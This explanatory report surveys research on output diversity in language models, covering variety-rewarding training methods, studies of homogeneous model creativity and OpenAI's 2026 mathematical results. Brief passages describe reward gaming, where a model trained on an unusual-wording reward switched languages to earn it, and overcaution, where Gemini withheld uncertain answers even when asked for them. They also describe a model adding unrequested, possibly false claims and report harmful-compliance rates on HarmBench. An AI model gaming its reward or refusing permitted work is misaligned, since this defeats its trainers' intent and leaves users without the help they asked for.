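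### Rewarding differences in meaning

Li and colleagues propose DARLING, a method that rewards variety during reinforcement learning. A classifier groups the model's answers by meaning, and DARLING multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differ from it, so a poor answer gets a low reward even if it is unusual. Suppose a model writes four equally good programming jokes, two of which use the same pun on "bug". Each of those two differs from only two of the three other jokes, so it keeps two-thirds of its score, while the remaining jokes keep their full scores.

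Starting from Llama 3.1 8B, DARLING raised the NoveltyBench score slightly, from 5.28 to 5.49, and also produced better answers than ordinary GRPO, with an AlpacaEval win rate of 55.2% against 48.7%. However, more than half of that advantage came from not dividing each reward by the spread of rewards in the group. Removing this step from ordinary GRPO raised its win rate to 52.6% but barely affected its variety, which rose only from 2.08 to 2.28. DARLING's diversity therefore came mainly from its variety reward.

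NoveltyBench isn't a fully independent test of DARLING, because the researchers trained their classifier on the same human judgements that the benchmark's own classifier uses. This overlap is less likely to explain the maths results. The researchers compared DARLING with GRPO on four contest benchmarks, using each method to train the Qwen3-4B base model.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
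| Base | 14.3% | 50.2% |
| GRPO | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| DARLING | 26.9% | 61.0% |

Rewarding different solutions made the model more accurate both on a single attempt and over many. This shows that a model can keep its variety without giving up accuracy, at least while training still has room to improve it. But rewarding unusual word sequences instead of differences in meaning made single-attempt accuracy worse than GRPO's. The model often earned that reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was.

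An example from Li and colleagues shows a possible drawback of DARLING. A user asked for one shop to try first for a leather wallet, without the reasoning. Llama 3.3 70B answered "Amazon" all four times. After training with DARLING, it suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, but it justified each choice with several claims about warranties, materials or reviews. The suggestions were more varied, but the user had asked for no reasons, and each extra claim could be false. Li and colleagues did not test whether DARLING made the model less factual.

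### Recovering variety from the base model

DivPO can choose only among answers that the post-trained model still gives, so Samuel and colleagues also take examples from the base model. Their method, REDIPO, samples 16 answers to each prompt from each model. The post-trained model then rewrites the base model's answers in its own style. An AI judge removes unsafe answers, and a reward model removes poor ones. REDIPO pairs the remaining answers by similar quality, marks as better the answer in each pair that is less similar to its nearest neighbour, and trains on these pairs with ordinary DPO.

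The safety measure is how often the model complied with the harmful requests in HarmBench. The NoveltyBench figures are the number of distinct answers out of ten.

| Model | NoveltyBench, base | Post-trained | After REDIPO | Harmful compliance, base | Post-trained | After REDIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 6.00 | 41.3% | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 7.43 | 55.4% | 10.4% | 8.3% |
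| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 7.42 | 52.5% | 22.5% | 19.2% |

REDIPO recovered between 55% and 72% of the variety lost relative to the base model, and compliance with harmful requests did not rise. The small falls in compliance are within the margin of error, so they don't show that the models became safer. Other abilities mostly held up, although Llama followed checkable instructions 68.4% of the time, down from 74.3%.

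This is the best evidence so far that a model can regain variety on harmless requests and still refuse harmful ones. The result for ordinary DPO on Llama is consistent with this. It reduced variety to 3.67 and raised harmful compliance to 36.7%, so the less varied model was not safer. But the results don't show what caused the original loss of variety.

The method developers use to add variety seems to affect safety. DDPO, which gives more weight to training pairs whose preferred answer is unusual, raised Qwen3-4B's NoveltyBench score to 6.83 when trained on story prompts, but it also raised harmful compliance to 29.6%. With the same training prompts, REDIPO reached 5.88 with 7.5% harmful compliance. Samuel and colleagues did not test REDIPO without its safety filter, so the filter's contribution is unknown. Random pairs from the same filtered answers left OLMo's NoveltyBench score almost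 unchanged, so choosing pairs by variety was essential.

Supervised fine-tuning can also preserve more variety than it usually does. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that annotation-anchored training closed about 85% of the gap in story diversity between a 2.5-billion-parameter base model and its fine-tuned version, without lowering scores on ordinary knowledge and reasoning tests. Standard fine-tuning reduced diversity more in larger models.

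### Stories that still follow the same pattern

Stories counted as distinct answers can still have elements in common. When asked to invent a monster for an underground world, Qwen3-4B repeatedly described the ghost of a lost child, with names such as Hollow Echo and Glimmermaw. After training with REDIPO, it invented a Shattered Watcher and a Gloom-Spider, but also a Gloomshard whose backstory again involves a lost child.

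*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a paper for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), looks for this kind of repetition in creative writing by examining stories' emotional arcs (how their mood rises and falls) and types of opening. Both became less varied, even in models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity. The paper's preliminary explanation is that training exploits and amplifies implicit preferences in the training data, perhaps for hopeful endings.

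If this explanation is right, the reward for variety has to include the features that matter to readers. DARLING's classifier could treat two stories as different because one is about a baker and the other is about a sailor, even if both characters lose hope on the second page and regain it on the last. A developer could reward varied story arcs, but the model might then repeat itself in some other way that the reward doesn't measure.

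### Confidence and safety in the same tests

The main studies of these methods measured different combinations of variety, calibration and safety.

| Method | Variety | Confidence calibration | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | no | yes | no |
| Multi-answer RLCR | yes | yes | no |
| Calibration Fine-Tuning | yes | no | no |
| Soft Preference Learning | yes | yes, for option probabilities | no |
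| DivPO | yes | no | no |
| DARLING | yes | no | no |
| REDIPO | yes | no | yes |

None of them measured all three, so these results don't show whether a model with REDIPO's variety would also state its confidence accurately. Applying RLCR afterwards might help, but RLCR favours the most likely answer and could remove some of the recovered variety. Multi-answer RLCR avoids that conflict better, at least for questions with checkable answers, but it has no obvious equivalent for stories, which are not right or wrong.

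A single model would also have to recognise when variety is useful. Samuel and colleagues warn that REDIPO could encourage varied but wrong answers to factual questions, and they recommend it only for tasks where users want alternatives. GracefulRL lets users set a model's caution through the prompt, but DivPO's threshold and Soft Preference Learning's α are fixed during training. A user therefore can't adjust them when switching from asking for one reliable drug dose to asking for twenty unusual story plots.

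## What deployed models produce

Most people use large commercial models, whose developers combine rewards for helpfulness, accuracy and safety but publish little about how. Studies find that released models give very similar answers to open-ended requests. Yet in 2026, OpenAI's internal models solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

### Similar answers to open questions

The best-known evidence that models give similar responses comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description, from real chatbot conversations. They then sampled 50 responses per model to each of 100 requests, using settings that allow plenty of randomness. In 79% of cases, the average embedding similarity among one model's responses was above 0.8, on a scale where identical texts score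 1. Average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by different companies, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" to advertise a phone case.

A similarity score of 0.8 is high compared with the 0.1 to 0.2 for responses to unrelated requests, but any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than that. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore paired responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one describing time as a river and another describing it as a thief. About half of these pairs scored above 0.7, and 20–32% scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models' answers were unusually alike, but much less so than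 the original comparison suggested.

Schaeffer and colleagues also examined responses to a request for a metaphor about time, using a language model to identify what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of 750 responses from 15 recent models, and in 90.2% of the responses they obtained from the original study. People have compared time to rivers since Heraclitus, so a fair test would need human answers to the same request. The researchers tried to collect some online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

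Asking for a metaphor from a poet known for startling imagery, or telling the model to avoid what most models would write, reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable responses from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

Jiang and colleagues found that reward models, which score answers, may also contribute to sameness. They collected 25 human judgements per item and found that reward models matched people's ratings less well on responses that divided opinion. Training on such a reward could discourage an answer that some readers love and others dislike, even if its average quality is as high as that of a safer answer.

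### Models compared with people

*Large language models are homogeneously creative* (Wenger and Kenett, 2026) compares models with people. An earlier version, *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025), reports that they gave three creativity tests to 102 people and 22 models. The main comparison used seven of the models, each from a different developer. The tests were the Alternative Uses Test, the Divergent Association Task and Forward Flow, in which each word in a chain is whatever the previous word brings to mind. The last two columns of the table give the average embedding distance between two models' answers and between two people's answers.

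| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Distance between models | Distance between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent Association | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models were about as original as people, but their answers were much more alike than people's. Someone who got ideas from one model would see little wrong with them and might not discover that users of the other six had received similar ones.

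Part of the gap on the Alternative Uses Test comes from how the models phrase their answers. When Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word uses, the difference in distance between models and people fell from 0.28 to 0.14. Telling the models to be bold and promising $200 for the highest score also raised the distance between them, from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the human figure. Raising the temperature increased variety too, but soon produced gibberish (Dolan, 2026, *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*).

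Participants' use of chatbots is less of a concern here than in the metaphor study. Wenger and Kenett compared their participants with people who had taken the same tests in person before chatbots became common, and found broadly similar variety in the two groups' answers.

The comparison is weaker evidence about what causes the similarity. Wenger told Dolan that most models learn from roughly the same internet text, so some of the similarity may come from pretraining. All the models also had post-training, and Dolan notes that raw models might behave differently. Comparisons with base models suggest that they do, at least in how much a single model repeats itself.

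### Changes from 2023 to 2026

Today's figures understate the problem if each generation of models is more alike than the last. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) tested 68 models that 12 providers released between March 2023 and July 2026, and compared models from different providers that came out at around the same time. On the Alternative Uses Test, the average distance between their answers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The trend was downward in all 1,000 reanalyses, each with a different selection of models.

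Patel and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models are becoming less creative, but they measured only how similar the answers were. Two models could both improve and arrive at the same better idea. The study also collected only one response per model for each prompt and did not control for length, so a change in response length could have contributed to the trend.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, that the direction of the trend depends on the measure. They followed five families of open models from 2024 to 2026. The families moved 10% closer together by embedding distance, but 9.6% further apart when responses were matched sentence by sentence. In a separate test, sentence matching correlated more strongly than whole-response embeddings (0.61 against 0.42) with people's judgements of whether two responses had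 the same meaning.

Qiu and colleagues also compared each model's responses with one another. Of the 22 measures that changed significantly, 17 showed more repetition in newer models. Someone who asks a newer model the same question several times will probably get less variety than in 2024. Asking several models may still add variety, at least in details and wording.

The same study provides some evidence that post-training makes different models more alike. It compared OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 at matching stages of training. The embedding distance between the two models' responses fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR, so most of the drop happened during preference training. Sentence matching also showed the models converging. However, both recipes come from the Allen Institute for AI, and similar preference data could explain the convergence. The models' formatting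 and their opening and closing phrases became more different over the same stages.

### Solutions to open mathematical problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) writes in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

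According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems, or about 6% of all those it tried, and solved special cases of another 27%. About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Only 21% were counterexamples, so the model did much more than search for exceptions to conjectures. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing for OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro service, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

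A result from earlier in 2026 shows what "new" can mean here. It concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, a problem the mathematician Paul Erdős studied about 80 years ago. In a square grid with one-unit spacing, nearly every point has four neighbours one unit away, which makes about 2*n* pairs. In a large, finer grid where one unit equals √65 grid steps, nearly every point has 16 such neighbours, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². That makes about 8*n* pairs. Larger grids can use numbers with even more such sums, so the number of pairs per point keeps growing, but more slowly than any fixed power of *n*.

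Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could beat this kind of growth, but OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture. According to OpenAI's explanation, quoted in *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, a discussion started by tedsanders, the proof constructs arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many values of *n*, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Even for 10¹⁰⁰ points, *n*^0.014 is only about 25, but any fixed δ above zero refutes the conjecture. The construction was novel in the strict sense and contradicted what most specialists believed.

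eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model, not one built for mathematics or this problem, that OpenAI tried on a collection of Erdős's problems. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* reports that people rewrote the proof to make it clear. It also quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers as saying that no earlier AI proof had come close to the same standard.

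Later results covered more fields. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* ranges from high-dimensional geometry to quantum complexity, and puts the total cost of finding the solutions at about $2,000. One solution concerned quantum parallel repetition, which Yuen (2026) had spent a couple of years working on as a graduate student. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes that this batch felt personal in a way that previous announcements had not, because it answered questions Yuen cared deeply about.

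It is less clear how much will come of these results. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, which include a very slightly faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing. But he expects that mathematicians who understood the papers' new ideas could do many new things with them (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). Mathematicians advising OpenAI similarly called the release "the beginning, not the completion", as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release*.

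### Ideas without a proof

Most original ideas are harder to check than a theorem. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) found that experts in language processing, who didn't know who had written the research proposals they were judging, rated a model's proposals as more novel than those of other experts, but slightly less feasible. However, only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the model generated on a topic were distinct. Si and colleagues later had researchers carry out proposals from both sources, and the ratings of the model's ideas fell further than those of the experts' ideas. An idea that looks new in a proposal may therefore prove less valuable when someone carries it out.

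*IDEAFix* (2026) similarly reports that certain prompts made individual ideas more novel, but that different models' ideas remained much alike and skewed heavily towards digital technology.

Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) designed the CREATE benchmark to test originality on questions with checkable facts. A model must find many ways to connect two things, such as the actor Dakota Johnson and someone who has appeared in a fantasy film. Every link in a connection must be true, and the least specific link determines the connection's quality. Sharing a stepfather counts for more than sharing a nationality, because fewer people have the same stepfather. Each further connection scores its quality multiplied by its distance from the most similar connection already counted. The total score is the model's creative utility.

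On CREATE, GPT-5.5 scored highest of the models tested and Gemini 3.1 Pro lowest. Wadhwa and colleagues attribute Gemini's result partly to its tendency to withhold answers that might be false, even when prompted to give them. Training against errors could cause this kind of loss. CREATE does not deduct points for false connections, so a model that withholds uncertain connections omits some true ones and gains no points in return.

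Gemini's low score is weak evidence about the effects of training, because nobody compared it with a version trained to be less cautious. Claude Opus 4.7 also did badly, and the researchers think this was because it did not reason for long enough. The scoring may also penalise originality. When one of the researchers checked the AI judge's verdicts, nearly half of the links it had marked as false were true. These errors often involved obscure people and things, so some of the most surprising connections may have received no credit.

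The models mostly found similar connections, but a few good ones came from only one model. No model found most of the interesting connections, so pooling their answers would still turn up more of them than using any single model.

### How a repetitive model can discover something

The studies of sameness measure typical answers, but a mathematical discovery needs only one good answer. Suppose that one in a thousand of a model's attempts at a problem contains a workable new idea. A sample of 50 attempts would include such an idea only about 5% of the time, and one unusual answer would barely affect the average similarity. A sample of 5,000 would include at least one about 99% of the time, and a proof checker could pick it out. Metaphors have no comparable checker, so an excellent one may go unnoticed among thousands of similar ones.

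Most of the October results came from a single prompt, so large samples cannot explain them. But a model can try many approaches within one long answer. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, Marcus quotes the computer scientist Cal Newport, who says the model behind the Erdős result "thinks out loud" at length about whatever it is trying to solve. It can start on one approach and switch to another when the first fails. Measures that compare only final answers miss any variety in these abandoned attempts.

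A model also has a reason to leave the obvious approach when that approach fails. If the familiar argument does not prove a theorem, the model has to find another or give up. By contrast, a familiar metaphor about time answers the request well, so the model has no reason to look further unless the user asks for something unusual.

Finally, a discovery requires novelty but not variety. If a model produced the same construction for Erdős's problem in 50 attempts, its output would be completely homogeneous by Jiang and colleagues' measure, but the construction would still be new to mathematics.

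### What training contributed

Outsiders cannot tell whether post-training helped or hindered OpenAI's model on these problems, because they have no base version to compare it with. Correctness training may have enabled the model to reason for hours and detect its own mistakes, and without those abilities it might have solved almost nothing. The training may also have made the model abandon unlikely approaches too soon, so that a more exploratory version would have solved some of the other 3,600 or so problems.

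The published successes also give little information about how the model searched. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI released the prompts and compressed summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. Success rates depend on which problems are chosen. The October model made progress on 9% of the problems it was given, whereas an earlier OpenAI announcement reported a rate of 45%.

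A developer with access to the models could learn much more by testing copies saved at different stages of training on the same problems, with the same amount of computing, and publishing the failures along with the successes. Comparing several proofs of each solved problem would also show whether the copy that solved the most problems used fewer methods to solve them.
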